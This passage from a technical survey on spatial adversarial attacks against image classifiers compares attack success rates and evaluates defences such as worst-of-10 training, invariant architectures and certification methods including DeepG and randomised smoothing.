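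### Other comparisons of success rates

Published success rates are no better for ranking the attacks. The survey by Li and colleagues lists success rates of 100% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, 99.6% for stAdv, 90.0% for rotation and translation, and 67.7% for SemanticAdv. The SemanticAdv figure is for attacks on Face++, a commercial service that the attackers could not inspect. Against models to which they had full access, it succeeded 100% of the time. The survey reports the hardest setting that each paper tried, so its success rates mix white-box and black-box results.

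The attacks can also differ in their number of attempts. Qiu and colleagues made 17 SemanticAdv images per person, one for each attribute, and counted a success if any of them worked. Carlini and Wagner's attack had one image per person. At the threshold that allows one false match in 10,000, both methods succeeded for everyone on the ResNet-101 verifier described earlier. But a single attribute succeeded 76.64% of the time on average, and all 17 succeeded for 19.84% of people. An attacker who had to choose the attribute in advance would do worse with SemanticAdv than with pixel noise.

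SemanticAdv did have an advantage against commercial services. With the strictest version of each attack, Face++ accepted 67.69% of SemanticAdv's images at the looser threshold, compared with 56.12% for the best pixel-wise attack and 37.24% for Carlini and Wagner's. The best pixel-wise attack had to stay within 8/255 of the original, while SemanticAdv had no pixel limit. On AliYun at the stricter threshold, the lead was only 19.5% to 18.0%. The AliYun percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 image pairs, so that lead would be three images.

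### Whether pixel-wise robustness carries over

Adversarial training on ℓ∞ noise is a standard defence against pixel-wise attacks. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether it also helps against rotations and shifts.

| Test | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, noise-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99.31% | 98.65% | 92.62% | 80.21% |
| Grid of shifts | 89.80% | 34.13% | 66.17% | 59.02% |
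| Grid of rotations | 70.98% | 72.03% | 24.71% | 20.98% |
| Grid of both | 26.02% | 1.20% | 2.80% | 6.02% |
| Gradient ascent on both | 79.84% | 81.23% | 62.69% | 33.24% |

On MNIST, noise training made the model much more vulnerable to spatial attacks, and almost all of the added vulnerability was to shifts. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under the combined grid from 2.80% to 6.02%, but lowered accuracy under shifts alone and under rotations alone. Engstrom and colleagues describe pixel-wise and spatial robustness as largely orthogonal, meaning that you can infer little about one from the other. This description fits the CIFAR-10 results well but understates the harm that noise training did on MNIST.

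Gradient ascent alone leads to the wrong conclusion on both datasets. It suggests that noise training slightly improved spatial robustness on MNIST and nearly halved it on CIFAR-10, but the combined grid shows that robustness collapsed on MNIST and rose slightly on CIFAR-10. The gradient attack became more effective against the noise-trained CIFAR-10 model even though the model was no easier to fool. Perhaps the training smoothed the loss, so that gradients led to higher maxima, but Engstrom and colleagues did not test this.

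Training against pixel noise did not stop smooth warps either. Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv on five networks, each trained in three ways to resist such noise. The attack succeeded in 28% to 50% of cases, while FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's attack never exceeded 23%. stAdv had succeeded almost every time on ordinary networks, so noise training may have halved its success rate.

It is unclear, though, whether the warps were made for the defended networks or the original, undefended ones. Xiao and colleagues call the setting white-box, but also say that they tested images "generated against" the original networks. The results for Carlini and Wagner's attack suggest that the images were made for the original networks. The attack succeeded only 4.6% of the time on a network trained on FGSM noise, although such training usually gives little protection against a stronger attack aimed directly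 at the network. If so, a direct stAdv attack on the defended networks would probably have succeeded more often. The comparison is also uneven because the noise attacks stayed within the limit used in training, while stAdv had no hard limit on the warp.

A photograph of a cinema beside a tower illustrates the difference. FGSM, the Carlini and Wagner attack, and a warp each made an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the photograph "missile" and respond mainly to the tower. A noise-trained classifier labelled the FGSM and Carlini and Wagner images "cinema" and responded to the building. It still labelled the warped image "missile". This is a single example, but it shows that a defence can work against noise but fail against a warp with the same target label.

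The evidence on attribute-based attacks is very limited. Qiu and colleagues trained a network to identify ten people, using adversarial training with noise of up to 8/255. It correctly identified 86.7% of ordinary photographs, 46.7% of PGD images and 10% of SemanticAdv images. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 30 photographs, which would mean 14 correct answers on PGD images and 3 on SemanticAdv images. The 95% confidence intervals would then be roughly 28% to 66% for PGD and 2% to 27% for SemanticAdv. The difference between the two attacks is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Again, only the PGD noise had to stay within the limit used in training.

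Qiu and colleagues also tested a detector that looks for manipulated images by comparing a network's predictions with its internal responses to facial attributes. When set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary photographs, it flagged 8% of the SemanticAdv images and 12% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack, so against both attacks it was about as good as flagging images at random.

### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

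Each of these studies tests a defended model on an attack that its training did not include. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a general method, with a set of attacks that includes elastic warps and simulated weather as well as pixel noise. Choosing comparable attack sizes is difficult because there is no common scale for a 2-pixel warp and a density of fog.

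One benchmark scores a model by comparing its accuracy under an attack with that of models trained on the same attack. Suppose a noise-trained model keeps 30% accuracy under a warp and 20% under fog. If a warp-trained model keeps 60% under the same warp, the noise-trained model scores 50 out of 100 for warps. If a fog-trained model keeps only 25% under the same fog, the noise-trained model scores 80 for fog. The noise-trained model therefore has more room to improve on warps, even though its raw accuracy is lower under fog. A later revision of the benchmark, ImageNet-UA, has 18 new non-ℓp attacks.

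A classifier can have a high average score on such a benchmark and still fail completely against one attack, so a tester who expects tilted images needs the result for rotation alone. The scores also depend on how well the reference models trained. There seems to be no comparable test of all three kinds of attack on a current multimodal model. The 2019 comparison by Joshi and colleagues used a network with three convolutional layers.

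### Combining attacks

An attacker can rotate an image and then add noise to it. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the worst combination by running PGD together with a grid search over rotations and shifts. Accuracy fell by roughly the sum of the drops each attack caused separately.

Suppose noise alone fools a model on 20% of images and rotation alone on 30%. If rotation worked on every image where noise did, and combining them fooled the model on no others, accuracy would be 70%. If the attacks worked independently, it would be 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. If their success rates added, it would be 50%, and testing the attacks separately and reporting the lower accuracy, 70%, would overstate robustness by 20 points.

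The additive rule doesn't always hold, even within one kind of attack. On ImageNet, the ordinary model's losses from shifts alone and rotations alone add up to 46.5 points, close to the 44.5 it lost under the combined grid. On MNIST, the loss from the combination was almost twice the sum of the separate losses.

If the attacker adds noise before rotating the image, interpolation averages neighbouring pixels and weakens any fine pattern in the noise. Adding the noise last avoids this. The full search runs PGD separately at each of the 775 grid points, which at 20 steps per run takes 15,500 forward and backward passes per image. A faster version tries a few random transformations and runs PGD only on the one with the highest loss, but it can miss the worst combination of transformation and noise.

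Adding noise to attribute edits gives mixed results. Gao and colleagues, as described earlier, did far more damage with a smile edit and faint noise together than with the edit alone. Qiu and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack after an attribute edit, which raised the acceptance rate on Face++ from 37.24% to 47.45% but lowered it on AliYun at the stricter threshold from 9.5% to 8.5%. Testers should run each attack alone as well as in combination, because they can't tell from a failure under the combination which part caused it.

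### Warps that only help pixel noise

Many recent papers mention rotations or warps but describe pixel-wise attacks. The attacker in these papers cannot inspect the target model, so they make the noise on a surrogate (a model they do have access to) and hope that it also fools the target. Noise made this way often depends on quirks of the surrogate. To avoid this, the attacker warps the image in N random ways at each step and averages the gradients:

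g = (1/N) · Σ ∇ₓ J( f(Tₙ(x′)), y ).

Here x′ is the current attacked image, f the surrogate, Tₙ the n-th random warp, y the correct label and J the loss. The attacker uses g to update the noise on the unwarped image, clips the noise to the ℓ∞ limit, and gives the target model only unwarped images.

*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* moves the four corners of the image at random to simulate a change of viewpoint. Noise made on a ResNet-50 surrogate without warps fooled ConViT, a vision transformer, 13.7% of the time. Elastic warps raised this to 23.0%, thin-plate splines to 37.5%, affine maps to 41.3% and perspective maps to 49.3%. These figures don't measure how well ConViT handles a change of viewpoint, and the paper states that the viewpoint analogy is only a geometric motivation.

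The benefit of random resizing and padding depends on the target. Li and colleagues report that the technique raised transfer success by about 20% on ImageNet, but in the Face++ test by Qiu and colleagues it raised success only from 53.89% to 56.12% at the looser threshold.

For object detection and segmentation, the attacker has to warp the label along with the image. Liang and Pun found that earlier methods did not, so the surrogate's loss compared each prediction with a label in the wrong place. They tested four attacks on street scenes and measured the average overlap between predicted and true regions. The models scored 66.20% on clean images, 24.50% under attack with unwarped labels, and 11.34% under attack when the labels were warped too. On colonoscopy images, warping the labels lowered the score under attack from 49.91% to 31.80%. For one attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of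 the image, it also lowered the surrogate's own score under attack, from 38.62% to 3.90%.

Their derivation assumes that a model's prediction for a warped image is approximately the warped prediction for the original. Spatial attacks search for images where this fails. The two results are compatible because the averaged gradient only requires the assumption to hold for most warps, so a spatial attack can still succeed by finding a single exception.

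A reader can tell the two uses apart by checking the image that the target model receives. If every pixel is within a small fixed limit of the corresponding pixel in the original, the attack is pixel-wise, whatever happened during the search. Even a 0.3-pixel shift of a sharp black-and-white edge changes some pixel values by 0.3, almost ten times the usual limit of 8/255.

### The attacks side by side

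The table compares the attacks. Where the number of free values depends on image size, the count is for a 224 × 224 colour image. The count for mixed feature maps comes from the street-scene version of SemanticAdv.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Free values | Usual measure of size | Tools needed | What a failure can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | The value of every pixel | 150,528 | ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm | Gradients, a surrogate or many queries | Sensitivity to faint patterns that people overlook |
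| Rotation and shift | An angle and two distances | 3 | Degrees and pixels | Model outputs and ordinary image software | Reliance on upright, centred pictures |
| Flow field | The source position of every pixel | 100,352 | Largest displacement or roughness | Usually gradients and bilinear sampling | Sensitivity to fine distortion, or only to blur |
| Pose in depth | The object's angles and position | About 6 | Degrees and distance | A 3D model or radiance field | Viewpoints missing from the training data, or poor rendering |
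| Attribute values | The strength of named attributes | 1 to 6 in the tests by Joshi and colleagues | Range of attribute values | A generator trained on labelled attributes | Reliance on the attribute, or on something that changed with it |
| Mixed feature maps | Mixing weights inside a generator | Up to 262,144 | Smoothness of the weights | A generator and gradients | Sensitivity to small changes around the edited attribute, seldom to the attribute itself |

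## Training against spatial changes and proving robustness

Training on rotated, shifted or warped images makes a classifier harder to fool, but finding fewer failures in a search doesn't prove that none remain. A certificate proves that no transformation within set limits changes the prediction. Most certificates so far cover small networks and small images, and those for ImageNet hold only with a stated probability.

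### Augmentation, worst-of-10 training and voting

The simplest defense is to rotate and shift every training image at random. Engstrom and colleagues compared this augmentation with worst-of-10 training, which draws ten random transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. They also tried voting, which needs no retraining. The model classifies several randomly transformed copies of the input, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

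The table gives accuracy under their grid search, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10%. The last column gives accuracy on unchanged images, without voting.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet with voting | ImageNet, unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% | 40.21% | 75.96% |
| Random augmentation | 95.79% | 58.90% | 32.90% | 44.46% | 65.96% |
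| Worst-of-10 | 97.32% | 69.17% | 52.76% | 56.45% | 76.14% |

Augmentation nearly eliminated the vulnerability to spatial changes on MNIST. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under the grid search by 1.5 points but lowered accuracy on unchanged images by ten. Accuracy against shifts alone also fell, from 60.42% to 45.72%. Worst-of-10 training raised accuracy under the full grid by 21 points without lowering it on unchanged images. It isn't clear why augmentation did so much worse, since both methods train on transformed images.

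Worst-of-10 training does better in the worst case partly because it trains the model on more images that it misclassifies. When failures are rare, a set of ten random transformations includes one almost ten times as often as a single random transformation does. The method needs ten forward passes and one backward pass per image, while ordinary training needs one of each, so training takes about six times as long. Engstrom and colleagues expect that a better search during training would help further, but more random tries soon require too much computation.

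Voting helps only if the model is right on most of the copies. In a task with two labels, if a model is right on 70% of copies, a majority vote among eleven copies is right 92% of the time, but if it is right on 40%, the vote is right only 25% of the time. The results fit this. Voting lowered the ordinary MNIST model's accuracy under the grid from 26.02% to 18.80%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the ordinary model's accuracy to only 7.85% and lowered its accuracy on unchanged images by 12 points. Voting worked much better on a CIFAR-10 model with worst-of-10 training over a wider range of transformations, which reached 81.52%.

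The random draws also complicate the test. If they alone make a vote wrong 1% of the time, it will almost certainly be wrong at least once across 775 grid points. A tester should therefore repeat each failure with fresh draws and report how often it recurs.

Testing a defended model requires as thorough a search for attacks as testing an ordinary one. The augmented CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 79.92% under a worst-of-10 attack but only about 59% under the grid. Training with both black and mirrored fill removed most of the dependence on fill described earlier, and the resulting model's accuracy was 56.95% under the black-filled grid and 52.60% under the mirrored one.

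### Penalising inconsistent answers

Worst-of-10 training rewards the right label on a transformed image, but doesn't directly ask for the same answer on the original. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-Inducing Regularization Using Worst-Case Transformations Suffices to Boost Accuracy and Spatial Robustness*, add a penalty for that. If x′ is the worst transformed copy of x that the search found, the training loss becomes

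L(f(x′), y) + λ · D(f(x), f(x′)),

where D measures how far apart the two predictions are and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They report that this cut the relative error under spatial attack by about 20% on CIFAR-10. A model that failed on 30% of images, for example, would then fail on 24%.

They also prove that, with unlimited data, spatial robustness need not reduce ordinary accuracy if the transformations form a group. In a group, any two transformations combine into another allowed one, and each can be undone. Rotations limited to 30 degrees don't qualify, because two 20-degree rotations make a 40-degree one, and resampling loses detail that no reverse rotation restores. The theorem is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular model will keep its accuracy.

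*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) regularises attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. In one example, the unregularised model misclassifies a rotated milk can as a cocktail shaker, while the regularised model still classifies it correctly. In some examples, the unregularised model's attribution map highlights the same region before and after the transformation but the predicted label changes, so a consistent map does not guarantee that the label will stay the same.

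Neither penalty guarantees anything about transformations that the training search missed.

### Training on warps and noise together

Zhang and Wang train against flow fields and pixel noise at once. With θ for the model's weights, ω for the flow field, T for the warp and δ for the noise, they solve

min over θ of max over ω, δ of L(T(x, ω) + δ, y; θ).

Each step of the inner search takes two forward and backward passes. The first updates the flow with the noise held fixed, and the second warps the original image with the new flow and updates the noise. The noise limit applies to changes made to the warped image, so the attacker gets the full noise allowance on top of the warp. A ten-step search takes 20 passes per training image, plus one to update the weights.

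Zhang and Wang found that combining warps and noise made a stronger attack than using either alone, and reported that training on the combined attack improved robustness to warps, noise and both together. This result applies to the small warps they trained on, so a tester still has to search over rotations separately.

### Architectures that tolerate shifts or rotations

A designer can build tolerance to a transformation into the network instead of training the network to ignore it. The best example in this report is Michaeli and Soudry's alias-free transformer, which lost only half a point under the worst cyclic shift.

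Another way is global average pooling, which replaces each grid of responses with its average, discarding their positions. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) finds that this strongly improves robustness to shifts but not to rotation or scaling. All its models lost accuracy roughly linearly as the rotation angle rose from 0 to 20 degrees, and the pooled networks did no better than the baseline. This makes sense because a shift only moves a detector's response, while a rotation can stop the detector from responding at all, as when a filter for vertical edges misses an edge that has turned.

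A designer can make a network handle rotations by applying every filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart, and pooling over them at the end. If every layer treats the orientations alike, the network gives exactly the same answer after a quarter turn. This isn't guaranteed for a 20-degree rotation, which requires resampling the image. Exact invariance is also a defect when orientation determines the label, as with a 6 and a 9.

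Spatial transformers estimate how an image has moved and straighten it before classification. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) reports that such a network, applied to moth photographs and medical images, was more accurate and more robust than a plain classifier. It measured robustness on a fixed set of rotated and rescaled copies, whereas an attacker could search for an angle at which the straightening step fails.

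### Whether spatial and pixel-wise robustness conflict

Training against noise made Engstrom and colleagues' MNIST model much easier to fool with shifts. This could be a flaw in that training method or a conflict that no method can avoid. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, and Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Have It All?*, prove that robustness to noise conflicts with robustness to spatial changes in simple statistical settings.

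An artificial example shows how this can happen. Suppose each image has one strong pixel, close to 1 for one class and close to −1 for the other, and 10,000 weak pixels. Each weak pixel leans towards the correct class by 0.02 and has independent random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak pixels has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time. Shuffling the pixels doesn't affect this average, but moving each weak pixel by 0.04 towards the wrong class reverses the lean and reduces accuracy to 2.3%.

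A classifier that uses only the strong pixel withstands the noise, because a change of 0.04 can't turn 1 into −1, but it fails if a small shift puts a weak pixel in the strong one's place. A classifier that uses the average withstands shifts but not the noise.

The example depends on the strong pixel being recognisable only by its position. In a photograph, a dog's ear has a pattern that a network can detect wherever it appears, so a classifier can in principle rely on strong evidence and still tolerate movement. Theorems of this kind prove that a conflict can exist, but not necessarily in photographs.

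The experiments give stronger evidence of a conflict between different kinds of robustness. Tramèr and Boneh found on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that no model trained against several kinds of attack matched the models trained against each one separately. Kamath and colleagues found that augmentation with larger transformations steadily lowered robustness to noise, and that training on larger noise steadily lowered spatial robustness. They also proposed starting with easy perturbations and gradually making them harder, which improved both kinds of robustness. So at least part of the conflict comes from the training method.

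Results in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) also suggest that the conflict varies. They attacked MNIST models with 100 random shifts per image, each of up to 2 pixels. The attack succeeded on 52.0% of images for an ordinary model, 45.5% for one trained with noise, 4.0% for one trained with random shifts and 1.0% for one trained with both. Noise training did no visible harm here, but this is weak evidence against the trade-off, because the difference between 4.0% and 1.0% is about three images and the paper doesn't report how well the models withstood noise.

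Joint training probably gives useful robustness of both kinds, but somewhat less of each than a specialised model has. How much less depends on the data, the limits and the method.

### What a grid leaves open

Testing every case can prove robustness to some transformations. For example, there are only 49 whole-pixel shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, so a model that classifies an image correctly under all 49 is robust to those shifts on that image. Rotations can't be tested exhaustively because there are infinitely many angles. If the tested angles are 2 degrees apart and the image is 299 pixels wide, an untested rotation can put a corner almost 4 pixels from its position in the nearest tested rotation.

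GeoRobust relies on an estimate of how fast the model's margin can change between the transformations it tests, but this estimate can be too low. Certificates avoid this risk. Some bound the pixel values that a range of angles can produce, then bound the network's outputs for those values. Others modify the classifier so that its outputs cannot change quickly as the image is transformed.

### Bounding pixel values over a range of angles

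As an image rotates, each output pixel traces a curve, with the angle on one axis and the brightness on the other. The exact curve is complicated, but the resampling formula is known, so a program can enclose it between two straight lines. DeepG, the method of Balunović and colleagues, does this in three steps:

1. Compute the pixel's value at some sample angles, and find the line that stays below all of these values while lying as close to them as possible on average.
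2. Use a limit on the curve's slope to bound how far the curve could dip below the line between the samples.
3. Lower the line by that amount.

It does the same from above. In their example, a pixel of a rotated digit has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The initial lower line is 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle. The curve could dip below this line by up to 0.08, and the calculation has a tolerance of 0.02, so the final line is 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a valid lower bound for every angle from 0 to 45 degrees.

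A verifier then carries the bounds through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label exceeds the highest possible score for every other label, no angle in the range can change the prediction.

Linear bounds are better than a fixed minimum and maximum for each pixel because they capture how pixels change together. Suppose one pixel fades as the transformation parameter t goes from 0 to 1, with value 1 − t, while its neighbour brightens, with value t. Let the network's margin be the sum of the two pixels minus 0.5, so the true margin is always 0.5. With separate intervals, both pixels could be 0 at once and the margin could be −0.5, so the proof fails because of an image that no value of t can produce.

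For rotations of up to 30 degrees on MNIST, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images, while intervals certified 7.1%. For shifts of up to 2 pixels, the figures were 77.0% and 0%. Random search found a failure on only 1% of images under those shifts, and DeepG's bounds were too loose to determine whether failures exist for the remaining 22%.

Training affects how much a verifier can prove. These are the models from the shift experiment above.

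| MNIST training | Random attack succeeded | DeepG certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Random shifts | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| Noise | 45.5% | 20.2% |
| Noise and random shifts | 1.0% | 77.0% |

Adding noise training to random-shift training barely changed the attack's success rate but raised the share of images certified as robust by 30 percentage points. The loose bounds used for certification include images that differ slightly from any real shift, and a network that tolerates noise also classifies those images correctly. Noise training can therefore make spatial robustness easier to prove even when it does little to improve it.

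### The latest certified results

To speed up DeepG, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, replaced its repeated optimisation with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. They proved that the best line touches at least one of the sampled values, so their method, Super-DeepG, only has to compare a short list of candidates. Certifying one MNIST image for rotations of up to 30 degrees took 0.40 seconds, against 210.72 for DeepG. Part of this 526-fold gain comes from the hardware, since DeepG cannot use a graphics processor.

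The extra speed also allows more precision, because a faster program can divide the range into smaller pieces, which gives tighter lines. Super-DeepG certified 86% of the MNIST images with 6-degree pieces and 98% with 1-degree pieces. That 98% was every image the network classified correctly without rotation.

The table gives strict certificates for rotation. CGT trains networks specifically for certification, and FGV is a fast verifier based on intervals. Percentages are of all test images.

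| Dataset and network | Rotation limit | Correct without rotation | Certified | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise-trained | 30° | 98% | 98% | Super-DeepG |
| MNIST, CGT | 30° | 99.2% | 94.3% | Super-DeepG |
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained | 10° | 74% | 65% | Super-DeepG |
| CIFAR-10, CGT | 10° | 80.5% | 63.2% | FGV |
| TinyImageNet, CGT | 5° | 26.0% | 13.1% | FGV |

The networks in the two noise-trained rows were each tested on 100 images, compared with up to 10,000 for the CGT rows, so the 65% is uncertain by about nine percentage points. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs based on ImageNet, Super-DeepG also certified 18% of images for a network without geometric training.

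FGV divides the rotation range for each CIFAR-10 image into 100,000 pieces of 0.0002 degrees and still takes about a second. Its bounds are loose, but they suffice on networks trained for them. On the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network, its certified share levelled off at 23%, while Super-DeepG reached 65%. A low certified share can therefore be due more to the verifier than to the network.

Readers comparing papers also have to check which images each percentage covers. Balunović and colleagues report 87.8% for 10-degree rotations on CIFAR-10, excluding images that the network misclassifies before rotation. Cohen and colleagues include those images and report 65%. The two results appear equally good, since 87.8% of 74% is 65%. Excluding misclassified images can make a poor classifier look better. DeepG certified 82.2% of the correctly classified images for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 under 2-degree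 rotations, but the network classified only 40.2% of images correctly before rotation, so the certified share of all images was about 33%.

Flow fields need a different treatment, and *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020) develops constraints for them. If the only limit is on how far pixels can move, each pixel of a greyscale image can move independently of its neighbours. A separate interval of values for each pixel then describes the possible images exactly, so a tester can use a verifier built for pixel noise, with a different limit at each pixel. Adding a smoothness limit makes each pixel's movement depend on its neighbours', and the intervals become too loose.

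### Perspective and camera movement

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the pixel bounds to perspective maps, which cover a camera that turns in place or moves past a flat scene. Each pixel's source position is now a fraction whose denominator depends on the angle. If the denominator reached zero, the position would jump and the slope limit would fail. In the paper's tests, this could happen only at yaw angles of 72 degrees or more, far outside the certified range.

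Benchmark networks were verified for camera rotations between 0 and 5 degrees, using 100 images from each dataset. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images.

| Rotation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | 25% | 7% | 0% |

A classifier used to inform pilots whether the runway is visible was trained without any robustness training. It was certified as robust on 16% of images under camera movements of 10 centimetres and on 1% under rotations of 1 degree.

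Durand and colleagues read these results as evidence that the networks are highly vulnerable to camera movement. They may be, but a network can classify an image correctly throughout the range of movement even when the verifier can't prove it. The verifier's bounds can include images that no camera would produce, and even a verifier that always reaches an answer about its bounds can reject a network because of one of them. The bounds get looser as the range grows, and the certified share for yaw on MNIST fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 and 0% at 10. Cohen and colleagues gained 12 points on MNIST just by splitting the range into smaller pieces, a remedy Durand and colleagues also mention. A random search on the uncertified images would show how many of them fail.

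### Smoothing over random transformations

Pixel bounds don't yet scale to large ImageNet networks, but randomised smoothing does because it treats the network as a black box. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) defines a smoothed classifier that returns the label the original network gives most often under random transformations of the input. This adds a robustness guarantee to the voting method of Engstrom and colleagues.

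Take shifts that wrap around, so that no content leaves the image, and draw the random shift from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each direction. Let pA be the probability that the network returns the most common label and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed answer cannot change for any shift shorter than

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 10 pixels, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 5 × 2.56 = 12.8 pixels. The limit applies to the length of the shift. Nine pixels across and nine down come to 12.7 and are safe, but ten and ten come to 14.1 and aren't covered.

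The formula works because adding an attacker's shift to the random shifts moves their centre by the same amount and leaves their spread unchanged. In the worst case, a straight boundary separates the shifts that give the right label from those that don't. If 90% of the random shifts give the right label, that boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. The attacker has to move the centre that far, 12.8 pixels, to make the vote a tie.

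A larger σ increases the radius only if the network still gives mostly the same label under the larger random shifts. The exact value of pA is unknown, so the program estimates it from a sample. If 1,000 random copies all get the same label, pA is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 24.6 pixels. If 100,000 copies all did, the radius would be about 38 pixels. The certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and it covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network used without the voting.

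This argument fails when the image is resampled, because each resampling adds blur. Rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 20 therefore gives a different result from rotating it once by 30. Half-pixel shifts also have this problem. For whole-pixel attacks, rounding each random shift to a whole number of pixels avoids it, but no similar fix exists for most rotation angles.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues therefore certify rotations through a finite set of sampled angles. They bound the ℓ2 distance between any rotated image in the range and the nearest sampled one, then use smoothing to certify the sampled images against changes of that size. Suppose the samples are 0.1 degrees apart and the image can change by at most 4 units of ℓ2 distance per degree. Every rotation is then within 0.05 degrees of a sample, so its image is within 0.2 of a sampled image. If smoothing with random pixel noise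 guarantees the same label within 0.32 of every sample, it covers the whole range. A pixel-wise guarantee is useless on its own against a 30-degree rotation, but here it only has to cover the differences between neighbouring angles.

With this method they certified 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Engstrom and colleagues' worst-of-10 model kept 61.06% accuracy under a grid of rotations. The first figure is a lower limit on one model's robust accuracy and the second is an upper limit on another's, so they can't be used to rank the two models.

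Two later methods extend smoothing to more complicated changes. DeformRS (Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) adds randomness to a flow field or to the parameters of a deformation, and reports 39% certified accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 10 degrees. GSmooth (Hao and colleagues, 2022) uses a second network to imitate transformations that are hard to describe with a formula, so the guarantee depends on how closely that network matches the real transformation.

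### The order of the tests

Tests that take the least compute should come first, because a single failure shows that the classifier isn't robust on that image and makes verification unnecessary. A tester can start with random transformations of every image, run a fine grid or GeoRobust on the images that pass, and use the verifier only on those that also pass the second test.

Suppose a model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 unchanged images, random transformations cause errors on 300 more, and a grid search finds errors on another 150. That leaves 450 images for the verifier. At the 7.58 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues report for Super-DeepG on CIFAR-10, checking them would take just under an hour. At the 2,390 seconds per image they measured for DeepG, it would take more than 12 days. If the verifier certifies 280 images and is inconclusive on the other 170, the true robust accuracy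 lies between 28% and 45%, and the tester should report both figures.

Theau and Ducoffe suggest using GeoRobust to narrow the range of angles to small dangerous zones, then passing those zones to an exact verifier. This can help map where a system fails, but a certificate for the full range must also cover the angles that the search set aside. The search results are still useful for that certificate, since the verifier can check the range in wide pieces where the margin looked large and in narrow pieces where it was small.

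If a model is too large for any verifier, the options are to deploy a smoothed version, which makes many predictions per image, or to report only the search results. A certificate also applies to only one interpolation rule and fill method, so the tester has to certify the model again if a software update changes how images are resized or padded.
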